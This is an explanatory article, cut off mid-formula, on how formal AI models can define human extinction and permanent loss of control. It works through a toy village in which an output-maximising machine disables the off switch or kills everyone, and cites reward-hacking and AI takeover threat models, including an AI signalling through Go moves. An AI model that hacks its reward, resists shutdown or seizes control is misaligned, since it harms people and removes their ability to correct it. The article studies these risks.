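# Defining human extinction and permanent loss of control in formal models of AI

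## What a formal model of an AI and its world contains

A formal model of an AI is a mathematical description of a machine that makes a series of choices in surroundings that change in response. Researchers use such models to work out what a machine would do if it pursued a given goal very well. Some use them to study whether a capable AI could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to control it, partly because experiments are a poor alternative. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) note in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already sure it is false, and that even indirect evidence typically requires someone to build a powerful AI first.

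A formal model of an AI and its world consists of a list of situations, a list of actions and some numbers. It contains no people who could die or lose control, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about extinction from it must first define which situations or numbers count as extinction. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and two of them can lead to different conclusions about the same model. To see where they differ, a reader needs some vocabulary and an example simple enough to work out by hand.

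### States, actions and policies

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from five ingredients:

- a set of states, each of which describes how things stand at one moment
- a set of actions, the options open to the decision-maker
- transition chances, which give the probability of each possible next state for every pair of a state and an action
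- rewards, which attach a number to each step
- a starting state, or a probability for each possible start.

In a medical application, for instance, the states are a patient's possible health conditions and the actions are the treatments a doctor could give. The word "Markov" means that the transition chances depend only on the current state and action. If it matters that the patient took a certain drug last year, the modeller has to include that fact in the state, because the state is the model's only record of the past.

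An absorbing state is one that the model never leaves after entering it, whatever anyone does. Death is the natural example in a model of a patient. But an absorbing state can be the best outcome in a model as well as the worst. One of Grand-Clément's worked examples has three absorbing states, which give rewards of 1, ½ and −1 at every step.

A history is the sequence of states and actions up to some moment. In some models the machine receives only observations, such as camera images, rather than the state itself, so its history is a record of observations and actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state or every history. It may be as simple as "always take this action in this state", or its choices may depend on everything that has happened so far or on chance.

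To compare policies, the modeller needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The most common one is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the first year, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten years away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 every year forever adds up to 10. The value of a policy is the probability-weighted average of this sum over all possible outcomes.

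The number of possible policies is enormous because a policy can depend on every detail of the past. But Grand-Clément proves that in any model with finitely many states and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well as every other policy, from every starting point. The proof uses the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the highest total that any action gives there, where the total is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Remembering earlier states doesn't help, since the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. In a small model, one can therefore find a best policy by listing all the policies that assign one fixed action to each state and comparing them.

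Some models do not include states. The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) consists of a set of policies, a set of outcomes and a table that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. An outcome can be an entire future, such as all the prompts, data and logs that a coding agent will ever see. This form is more general but less informative, because it does not describe how the world changes from one year to the next. A definition that identifies extinction with certain states would have to be restated in terms of outcomes to apply to such a model.

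### What a model stands for

People reason about a model because reasoning directly about what it represents is too hard, too slow or too dangerous. They then apply their conclusions to what the model represents. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of a doctor learning about a patient's bones from an X-ray.

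A model can be useful without being accurate, but it must contain whatever the argument is about. Kovarik and his co-authors give the example of Alice, who points her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob, who objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A crude drawing with the wrong distances could still help settle their dispute if it showed the Moon moving, but no amount of precision elsewhere would make up for leaving that motion out. They add that someone must have at least tried to make the model resemble its subject. Chess, for example, is a perfect model of the game itself but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

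Models of AI often fail this test where extinction is concerned. Kovarik and colleagues observe that many existing environments have no outcome at all that would represent the end of humanity. Where a suitable outcome does exist, the link to real people still comes from outside the mathematics, through what may be called an interpretation map, an assignment of a real-world situation to each state. Three real-world notions come up again and again:

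- Extinction means that no human being is left alive.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another lasting loss about as bad for humanity's future.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer steer what happens, or can no longer stop or correct an AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating economic collapse, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction and loss of control as the same outcome. Civilisation could survive a wrecked world economy, the species could survive the collapse of civilisation, and a large, healthy population could have no influence over its own future.

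### The reward that the machine maximises and the reward that people want

The model described so far has one reward, but work on AI risk usually needs two. The true reward scores what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score the machine maximises. They differ because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. Marklund and his co-authors describe a coding agent that a utility company uses to maintain the software of an energy grid. The company might reward it based on the number of outages and whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. These are sensible measures, but they leave out nearly everything else the company's customers value. A designer can also learn the proxy from data, by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting a neural network to their answers, but the result is still an approximation of the true reward.

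*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for when the difference between a proxy reward and the true reward matters. The two rewards are "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. In the paper's example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no switch between cleaning plans raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so omitting the kitchen is harmless in this sense. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

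The test is strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards can pass only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from scores that were never related to the true reward, and should also specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. Both points will matter for distinguishing an AI that causes a catastrophe from one that does something its designers dislike.

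### The village

The village and its numbers are invented for illustration, and the numbers are round so that readers can check the sums. The village is a toy model, a kind that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists alongside scale models and idealized models.

A machine runs a village, which is always in one of four states.

| State | What it stands for | Off switch | Proxy reward (output) | True reward |
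|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 100 people | works | 1 | 0.8 |
| B, disaster | 20 people | works | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C, dependence | 100 well-fed people | dead | 2 | 0.7 or 0.1 |
| D, empty | nobody | nobody to press it | 3 | 0 |

The village starts in A, and only there does the machine have a real choice. It has four actions:

- Wait: the village stays in A.
- Gamble: the village stays in A with chance 0.9 and falls into B with chance 0.1.
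- Seize: the village goes to C.
- Clear: the village goes to D.

From B, the village returns to A with chance 0.5 each year and otherwise stays in B. The chance that it is still in B after ten years is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. C and D are absorbing, which means the village never leaves them once it enters.

Each year has two rewards. The proxy reward is the machine's output, such as goods from a workshop that has more room to grow when fewer people need the land or have a say in its use. The true reward is the year's value by the designers' own standards. The designers agree on the value of A, B and D but disagree about C. Some think a secure and well-fed life is nearly as good as the old one and put it at 0.7, while others think a life nobody can change is worth very little and put it at 0.1. Nothing in the model can settle this disagreement, and more precise transition chances would not help.

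The people also decide each year whether to build a well or a school. Their decision takes effect only while the switch works, so they get what they chose in A and B. In C they can still vote, but the vote has no effect, and in D there is no vote. The choice affects neither the machine's output nor the chances of moving between states, so the calculation that follows does not include it.

### The best policy by output

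Because the machine chooses only in A, there are four fixed policies to compare. Here γ = 0.9, and each year the machine collects the reward of the state the village is in. The village starts in A, so every policy earns an output of 1 in the first year.

Waiting earns 1 a year for ever, which comes to 10. Seizing earns 1 and then 2 a year from the second year on, or 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Clearing earns 1 and then 3 a year, or 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The gamble takes slightly more work because the village can move back and forth. If V(A) and V(B) stand for the values of being in A and in B under this policy, then

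V(A) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V(A) + 0.1 × V(B))

V(B) = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(A) + 0.5 × V(B))

and the solution is about 9.3 for A and 8.5 for B. The same method gives the true value of each policy.

| Choice in A | Value by output | True value if C is worth 0.7 | True value if C is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Gamble | 9.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Seize | 19 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Clear | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

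The gamble is a bad choice by the measure in every column. The example includes it only to give the village a disaster from which it can recover.

Output and the true reward rank waiting and clearing in opposite orders, so the two reward functions are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and his co-authors. Someone who had watched the village only in A and B would have had little reason to expect this, because output and true reward both fall when the village moves from A to B, and output therefore looks like a reasonable proxy. The two diverge in states that nobody has yet visited.

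Every policy gets a reward of 1 in the first year, and no state gives more than 3 in any later year. Clearing at once gets 3 in every later year, so no policy can beat it, whatever the value of γ and even if the policy uses the past. With γ = 0.9, a machine that waits one year and then clears gets 1 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.2, compared with 28 for clearing at once. Clearing also ranks first by average reward per year, an alternative to discounting that *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes. It averages 3, while seizing averages 2, waiting 1 and gambling about 0.92.

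None of this is evidence about real machines, since the outcome follows from the value of 3 assigned to D. The calculation also doesn't use the column that describes the people. Without that column, the model is four letters and some numbers, and the policy with the highest output is still to clear the village in the first year.

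## Extinction defined by a map from model states to the world

The quickest way to bring people back into the calculation is to pick a subset of Ω (omega), the set of all states in a model, and call it "extinction". Vojtěch Kovarik, an AI safety researcher, calls this approach lazy in *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 sequence of posts that overlaps with his paper with van Merwijk and Mattsson. He proposes an alternative and credits van Merwijk with many of the ideas.

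Kovarik objects that a declaration only shifts the problem to justifying the choice of states. It also puts no constraint on the set, so he doubts that anyone could derive results from it. The village example supports his objection, because a modeller may declare any of the 16 subsets of its four states to be extinction. The policy with the highest output spends one year in A and every later year in D, so it ends in extinction under exactly the eight subsets that include D. A modeller could even declare A and leave out D, in which case clearing the village would count as saving it from extinction.

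### From states to situations

Kovarik starts from something people do whenever they use a model. Someone who uses arithmetic to keep track of apples takes the number n to mean that there are n apples in the box, and n + m to mean that they have put in another m. He turns this habit into two definitions:

- A formal interpretation of Ω is a pair (Ω′, φ). Here Ω′ is the state space of some other formal model, usually a more complex one, and φ (phi) is a function from Ω to Ω′. It gives each state ω in the simple model exactly one counterpart, φ(ω), in the complex one.
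- A real-world interpretation is also a function φ from Ω to Ω′, but Ω′ now consists of the possible states of the real world.

A model can have any number of interpretations, and they don't have to be accurate or even sensible. Kovarik therefore asks people to stick to one at a time. Otherwise someone could prove a result under a modest interpretation and then present it as if it held under a dramatic one.

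A state ω is extinction-level under φ if φ(ω) is a situation in which every person on Earth is dead. Kovarik adds that there must be no mitigating circumstance, such as everybody having moved to Mars or uploaded their minds to computers.

His examples show how much depends on how the model's states are interpreted. Two of them use Cart Pole, a standard exercise for learning programs in which a controller pushes a cart left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. Another uses a gridworld, a simple model in which an agent moves between squares on a board.

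| Model | What it stands for | Extinction-level states |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | a game between two friends | none |
| Chess | a war between two medieval kingdoms | none, though many people die |
| Cart Pole | a person playing Cart Pole on a computer | none |
| Cart Pole | a physical robot balancing a pole | none |
| Gridworld with a red button | an agent that ends humanity by stepping on the button | every state with the agent on the button |

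Kovarik thinks that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal could probably cause human extinction even if it began with control of a single robot. But it would have to take actions that Cart Pole doesn't contain, since the model covers only the movements of a cart and a pole. Cart Pole has no extinction-level states because of what it includes and how its states are mapped to the world, so their absence isn't evidence that the robot is safe.

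### The village under two maps

The village is also ambiguous, because it could be one small settlement in a world of billions, or its 100 people could stand for all of humanity.

| State | Local map: one village among many | Global map: the 100 people are everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A | an ordinary village | humanity living as usual |
| B | a village with 20 people | 20 people left on Earth |
| C | a village that cannot switch off its machine | a living humanity that cannot switch off its machine |
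| D | one empty village | nobody left alive |

No state is extinction-level under the local map, and only D is under the global map. B does not qualify, even though only a fifth of humanity remains. C is not extinction-level under either map, because its people are alive. The definition doesn't use the true reward, so this holds whether the designers value C at 0.7 or 0.1. The transition probabilities, the rewards and the best policy are the same under both maps.

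### Goals that rank extinction highest

Kovarik's fourth definition concerns goals. He treats a goal g as a ranking of possible states, which sets aside the hard question of how an instruction given to an AI turns into such a ranking. He assumes that the ranking compares every pair of states and is transitive, meaning that if g ranks one state at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it also ranks the first at least as high as the third. ω ≥g ω₀ means that g ranks ω at least as high as ω₀.

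A goal g "incentivises extinction-level Goodharting" under φ if there is some state ω₀ in Ω such that every state ω with ω ≥g ω₀ is extinction-level under φ. In symbols:

∃ω₀ ∈ Ω ∀ω ∈ Ω: ω ≥g ω₀ ⟹ ω is extinction-level under φ

In words, everyone is dead in every state that the goal ranks at or above a certain threshold. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

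When a model has finitely many states, a goal meets the definition exactly when all its top-ranked states, including ties, are extinction-level. If a threshold exists, the top states lie at or above it, so everyone is dead in them. Conversely, if everyone is dead in all the top states, any one of them can serve as the threshold. The longer wording is useful for models without a best state, such as one in which output could keep growing forever after the last person had died.

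The machine's output ranks the village's states in the order B, A, C, D, from lowest to highest. Under the global map, D can serve as the threshold, so maximising output belongs to the dangerous class. C cannot, because that threshold would include C, where people are alive. The true reward ranks A highest whatever value the designers give to C, so it is outside the class. A goal that ranks all four states equally is also outside the class, because any threshold that included D would include A, B and C too. Under the local map the class is empty, because the village has no extinction-level state. Whether a goal is dangerous in this sense therefore depends on the set of states and the map as well as on the goal.

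Kovarik writes Gext(Ω, φ) for the set of all goals that meet the definition. He can then restate the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction as the claim that Gext(Ω, φ) is large. He conjectures that this is false in models simple enough to analyse, but he leaves open what "large" should mean. Counting goals doesn't settle that question. Ignoring ties, there are 24 ways to rank the village's four states, and six of them, a quarter, put D, the empty village, at the top. But this fraction treats every ranking as equally likely to be someone's goal, and few people would choose to rank D highest.

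The definition also leaves out what the machine can do. Suppose the village were the same but the machine had no Clear action. Output would still rank D highest, so the goal would remain in the dangerous class under the global map, but the best policy would now be to seize control, and nobody would die. Kovarik accepts this consequence, noting that an AI might have a goal that favours extinction but lack the power to bring it about. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that someone can agree that an imperfect goal becomes deadly if an AI pursues it hard enough, yet still doubt the danger because they don't expect any AI to be able to pursue it that hard in practice.

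A dangerous goal can also fall outside the definition. Suppose the Clear action is restored and there is a fifth state, E, in which all 100 people are alive and free and output is 4 a year. E ranks highest by output, so maximising output is no longer in the class. But no action leads to E, so the machine's best policy is still to clear the village. Restricting Ω to states that the machine can reach would handle both examples. It would fail, though, if the gamble had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to E, because a ranking of states doesn't include the probability of reaching each one. E would then be reachable, but clearing would still score far higher on average.

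Someone who knew that D was extinction-level might instead change the goal, for example by giving D an output score of −100 rather than 3. The order from lowest to highest would become D, B, A, C, and the new goal would be outside the dangerous class. The best policy would then be to seize control, which is worth 19. The people would survive but could never again switch off the machine.

### When the map is formal and when it is not

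A modeller who wants φ to be fully mathematical could map the village onto a detailed simulation that has a separate entry, "alive" or "dead", for each of the 100 villagers. φ would then send D to the simulated situation in which all 100 entries read "dead". But the simulation contains no people either, so someone has to declare that this situation counts as extinction. The village's extinction-level states are then those that φ sends into the declared set of simulated situations. Kovarik concedes that when Ω′ is itself a formal model, his method is equivalent to the one he rejects but requires some extra work.

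Letting Ω′ be the real world avoids this, but then φ has to be a description in words, because nobody can write down the set of all possible states of the world or a mathematical function into it. Kovarik calls the result "semi-formal" and argues that it is often good enough, because the description can be made more precise when needed. "There are n apples in the box" is adequate until someone asks about 200 apples, when the modeller might add that the box breaks and the apples end up on the ground. The modeller can still leave the colour of the box unspecified. Similarly, "nobody" describes D well enough for every calculation so far, but it would need refining if someone asked about a villager who was away at sea when the machine cleared the village.

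Even a map into the real world puts no mathematical constraint on which states are extinction-level. For any subset of states, some map φ sends exactly those states to extinction. Kovarik gives an extreme example in which each state is an infinite sequence of digits. One sequence, chosen at random, stands for utopia, and all the others stand for extinction. A goal aimed at the one good state would have to include infinitely many random digits, so practically any goal that people could write down would be deadly. He calls the example silly because anyone could construct it whether or not real AI was dangerous.

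The map has an advantage over the declared set because it gives other people a claim to dispute. A modeller who only declares A to be extinction has said nothing that could be wrong. If they must also say what A stands for, they either describe it as 100 people leading ordinary lives, which isn't extinction, or give another description that readers can compare with the rest of the model. Readers can also ask whether 100 villagers are a reasonable stand-in for humanity. This advantage comes from the verbal description of the states rather than the symbols.

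### Harms that no single state reveals

φ assigns a situation to each state without regard to how the model got there. Kovarik illustrates the problem with Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. He imagines someone playing against a superintelligent AI that has harmful aims but can affect nothing except the board and has to obey the rules. Over many moves the AI could spell out messages to its opponent, and it might use them to take over the world. A single board position presumably couldn't carry enough information for that. And since φ takes account only of the current position, it gives that position the same meaning whether or not the earlier moves spelled out a message.

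The village example has a milder version of the same problem. A village that falls from A into B and then recovers is in the same state as one that never left A, and φ maps both to the same situation, in which 100 people lead ordinary lives. If 80 people died in the disaster and newcomers later took their places, those deaths appear only in the village's history.

One solution is to let Ω consist of whole histories, so that φ can give different meanings to two histories that end in the same state. This makes the model much larger. Even if histories record only states and not actions, the village has 1,024 possible histories of ten years and more than a billion of thirty years. Permanent extinction also changes from one absorbing state, D, to a growing family of histories, because a village that has been empty for two years has a different history from one that has been empty for three. No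 history ever repeats. The earlier method of listing and comparing four fixed policies no longer works.

If the only relevant fact about the past is whether a disaster has happened, the modeller need only split A into two states, one for a village that has had a disaster and one for a village that hasn't. But the modeller has to know in advance which facts about the past matter. In Kovarik's game of Go, this would mean anticipating every message the AI might send.

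### Why the definition requires every person to be dead

When Kovarik and colleagues announced their paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called literal extinction an odd thing to study, because it depends on questions that are very hard to reason about. For instance, the commenter said, an AI that had taken over might keep human minds in some form because aliens would pay for them. The commenter suggested instead using a threshold of a more than 50% chance that the AI kills over a billion people.

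Kovarik replied that his ideas don't depend much on which outcome one chooses, but that this threshold would include accidents after which people still control the future. B is an example under the global map, where the 100 villagers stand for about eight billion people. The loss of 80 villagers then represents about 6.4 billion deaths, well over the threshold of one billion. But B's off switch works, its people still make their own decisions, and the village will almost certainly have recovered within ten years.

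He also rejected the standard term "existential risk", since it includes futures in which humanity survives and does harm, for example by spreading factory farming to other stars. He wanted to single out cases in which one AI with the wrong goal takes over, which he thought would probably kill literally everyone.

Another commenter proposed keeping the word but changing its meaning. "Extinction", with a capital E, would mean an outcome in which people are completely powerless and their fate depends entirely on an AI that cares about nothing they care about. Such an AI might still spare them if another AI offered it something in return. The commenter argued that a model of literal extinction would have to include such bargains, while a model of capital-E Extinction could leave them out. C would probably count as Extinction too, because its 100 well-fed people can do nothing to stop a machine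 that cares only about output and would keep them alive only as long as doing so suited it.

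## The real-world outcomes that model states are meant to stand for

The commenters who argued with Kovarik disagreed about which real-world outcome a map should single out. Philosophers, forecasters, legislators and economists have answered much the same question for their own purposes. Their answers conflict when applied to the village, most of all over C.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves goes through the main candidate definitions in turn. She wants one that covers the events people have in mind when they worry about nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

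### Extinction, and what might replace humanity

Her first candidate is the extinction of the human species. One problem is that extinction is inevitable, if only because the universe will eventually run down until nothing can live in it. If humanity lasted as long as physics allowed, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that should affect decisions. The definition therefore needs the word "premature".

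The other fault is that the species could disappear without any great loss. Our descendants might evolve into a different species, or genetically enhanced people or AIs might replace us and be just as intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). Greaves therefore focuses instead on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. "Earth-originating" refers to where the life began, so people leaving a ruined Earth and living equally well elsewhere would not count as extinction. The term also excludes unrelated alien civilisations, because their survival would not make up for our loss.

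Under the global map, the 100 villagers stand for all of humanity, so D, the empty village, stands for human extinction. D meets the revised definition if the machine, which is still running, feels nothing, but not if the machine is sentient and intelligent, though the designers' true reward of 0 suggests that they expect nothing of value to remain. Greaves adds that even an unfeeling machine might later create many beings who live well, in which case human extinction need not be a catastrophe.

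The revised definition still misses cases that seem about as bad as extinction. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level forever, without rebuilding an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. It is an enormous loss if one adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but this is less clear on "person-affecting" views, on which the badness of an outcome depends on whom it is bad for. Greaves assumes for the sake of argument that extinction would be enormously bad and uses it as a yardstick for other losses.

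### Judging the loss afterwards

One definition classifies events by their actual outcomes, so that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

Nobody can then be certain at the time whether an event qualifies. A dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of AI may look permanent and still fall within a few years, in which case the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. Whether the village's disaster, B, qualifies depends on how long it happens to last. Suppose "a large fraction" means half, and γ is 0.9 as before. By the true reward, a stay in B destroys half the value of the future only if it lasts at least 16 years, which has a chance of about 1 in 33,000. Two villages could therefore suffer the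 same disaster, and only the one unlucky enough to stay in B that long would have had an existential catastrophe.

The definition may also count too many events as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. The small delay affects who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship. Under the definition, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe because it brought about the loss. She finds this a little strange but perhaps harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and refusing to help might just as easily have led to disaster.

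Requiring the harm to be reasonably predictable excludes the pedestrian, and it leads to a definition based on what people could expect beforehand. This works better than counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. Counting only such harm would also exclude the central examples, extinction and permanent dictatorship, because most of the loss from them lies in the centuries that follow.

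### Judging the loss beforehand

Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event e is an existential catastrophe on this approach if

E(V) − E(V if e) > α × (E(V) − E(V if X))

Here V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable.

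Greaves prefers to interpret "if e" in terms of what e would cause, an operation called counterfactual imaging, rather than as "given the news that e has happened". In another of her examples, a dictatorship has taken over and most people reasonably hope to overthrow it, but AI has secretly made it permanent. When people find out, the future looks far worse, so the discovery itself would count as the catastrophe under the "given the news" interpretation. Under the causal one, the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it, because finding out doesn't make the regime permanent.

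Her preferred version uses the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports. She also considers using objective chances drawn from ordinary large-scale theories of how people and politics behave, but there are many such theories and it isn't obvious which to use. A formal model avoids this difficulty because it has only one set of transition chances.

We can therefore apply the formula to the village. If everyone expects the machine to wait whenever the village is in A, the true value of the future is 8, and extinction would reduce it to 0.

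| The village is moved from A to | Value of the future afterwards | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| B, disaster | 7.1 | 11% |
| C, if a year there is worth 0.7 | 7 | 12.5% |
| C, if a year there is worth 0.1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| D, empty | 0 | 100% |

D is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%, and B is not one in either case. Designers who value a year in C at 0.7 won't count C as an existential catastrophe. Those who value it at 0.1 will count it if α is 50% but not if α is 90%, because the loss is just under 90%. Two designers could therefore agree on every fact and value in the village and still disagree about C because they chose different cut-offs.

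Because of discounting, B and C look almost equally bad when a year in C is worth 0.7, even though the village recovers from B and never leaves C. With γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to later years, the loss from B shrinks to about 1%, while the loss from C is still 12.5%.

A short disaster can also pass the test if it is bad enough. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. In the village, changing the true reward of B to −4 would make the expected loss from B about 109% of the loss from extinction, even though the village would stay in B for only two years on average. To exclude such cases, Greaves requires the loss to be permanent. Her preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

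The result also depends on what people expected beforehand. If the villagers already knew that the machine would clear the village after the first year, the value of their future would be only 0.8, and the clearing would not lower it further. Seizing control would even raise the value, to 7.1 or 1.7. Greaves discusses a similar problem for known catastrophes that have already happened. One of her answers is to use the probabilities from before the event was determined to occur, which in the village means before anyone switched on a machine with this goal.

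### Loss of potential

Most writers on existential risk use the term "existential catastrophe" rather than "extinction". Nick Bostrom's definition covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord defines the term as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Hilary Greaves asks what "potential" could mean.

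Potential might mean the value of the best future still possible. She objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. That objection doesn't apply to the village, where the chance of leaving C or D is exactly zero, but her other objection does. She describes a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so potential has hardly fallen, yet the takeover is surely a catastrophe.

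Suppose the village can also recover from C. A year in C is worth 0.1, and after the first year there is a single 1% chance of returning to A for good. The best possible future after a move to C is then worth 7.3, only 9% less than before the move. The expected value falls by 87%, almost as much as it would with no chance of return.

"Potential" might instead mean the expected value if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this definition, since many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes because people would not act well. The remaining option is to define potential as expected value, but she sees no reason to keep the extra word in that case.

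### Three permanent endpoints

Expected value combines everything into one number. Sienicki and Sienicki keep three outcomes separate and make permanence part of each:

- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive.
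- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, along with any realistic way of regaining it. People may be numerous and prosperous.

Humans who can no longer have children are not yet extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that inferring extinction from the loss of reproductive viability requires further assumptions about biology, surviving technology and what people might still do with it. Suppose the 20 people in B were all too old to have children. If they had stored embryos and the means to use them, the village might recover. If they had no such technology, a modeller could add a state that leads to D with certainty once the last of them dies. That state would still not be extinction-level in Kovarik's sense, because people are alive in it.

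They also warn that a description of the present state can't show that a loss is irreversible. Two societies may have lost the same things while only one has the means to recover. In the village, C is described as 100 well-fed people with a dead off switch, which could also describe a village that will repair the switch next week. C is permanent because its transition chances allow no recovery. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't make a loss irreversible either. If C had a 1% chance of escape, it would not be permanent disempowerment.

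Without the hatch, C under the global map fits their description of permanent disempowerment, B meets none of the three and D is extinction. But they say that calling disempowerment existential also requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whether losing them drastically curtails humanity's future. The designers who value C at 0.7 could therefore accept that it fits the description but deny that it is existential. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1 but don't say how to calculate it. Formal measures of human power are meant to provide such a calculation.

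They also treat successors differently from Greaves. They count the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they say that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would need to revise the classification.

### Death tolls and damage in forecasts and laws

Someone must eventually be able to settle a forecasting question, but nobody could do so after literal extinction. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus estimate the probability of human extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report a mean estimate of 5% as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. They repeat a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because extinction would prevent forecasters from being penalized for wrongly predicting survival.

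Applying "almost" requires a numerical threshold. Suppose a question counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 1,000 people remained. B would then count as extinction under the global map if its 20 people are taken literally. If the 100 villagers stand for eight billion people, B has 1.6 billion survivors and would not count. The village's likely recovery does not affect the result under either reading.

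Legislators have set much lower thresholds for harm. *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

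New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate also says "more than fifty people" and more than a billion dollars. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another legal summary, quotes the conditions that follow. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

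- gives expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault or theft if a human did it, with no human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's act covers similar conduct, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

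Earlier versions of both laws used higher death tolls. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a 2025 draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at "more than 100 people". The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) gives "100 or more" for the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Suppose the village is a real one of 100 people, as under the local map, and anyone who survives is unhurt. The deaths of all 100 would meet the RAISE threshold but not the one in the SB 53 draft.

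| Version | People killed or seriously injured | B, 80 dead | D, 100 dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 draft | more than 100 | too few | too few |
| New York, June 2025 | 100 or more | too few | enough |
| California, as signed | more than 50 | enough | enough |
| New York, as amended | more than 50 | enough | enough |

Under California's draft, a machine could have killed everyone in a small village without reaching the death toll that defined a catastrophe. That number changed between versions even though nothing about catastrophe had, and any other round number would have had the same problem.

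A court or regulator can count deaths without estimating the value of humanity's future or deciding whether successors matter. But the laws concern the risk of harm, so people can still argue about whether a risk was foreseeable and material before any harm occurred.

A death toll also does not measure whether the harm is permanent. An accident that causes $1.1 billion of damage is large enough even if everything is rebuilt within a year. C is not large enough, because nobody is hurt and nothing is destroyed. New York's list includes evading control, but only as a way of causing the required deaths, injuries or damage. A machine that left all of humanity healthy but permanently unable to switch it off would therefore not meet that definition.

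### Extinction as a utility of zero

Economists who want to compare extinction with economic growth have to measure both on one scale. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop an AI that can do all economically valuable work and will take over the important decisions. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the takeover. If the AI takes over, consumption might grow by 30% a year, or everyone might die at once.

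The planner's utility in a year with consumption c is

u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

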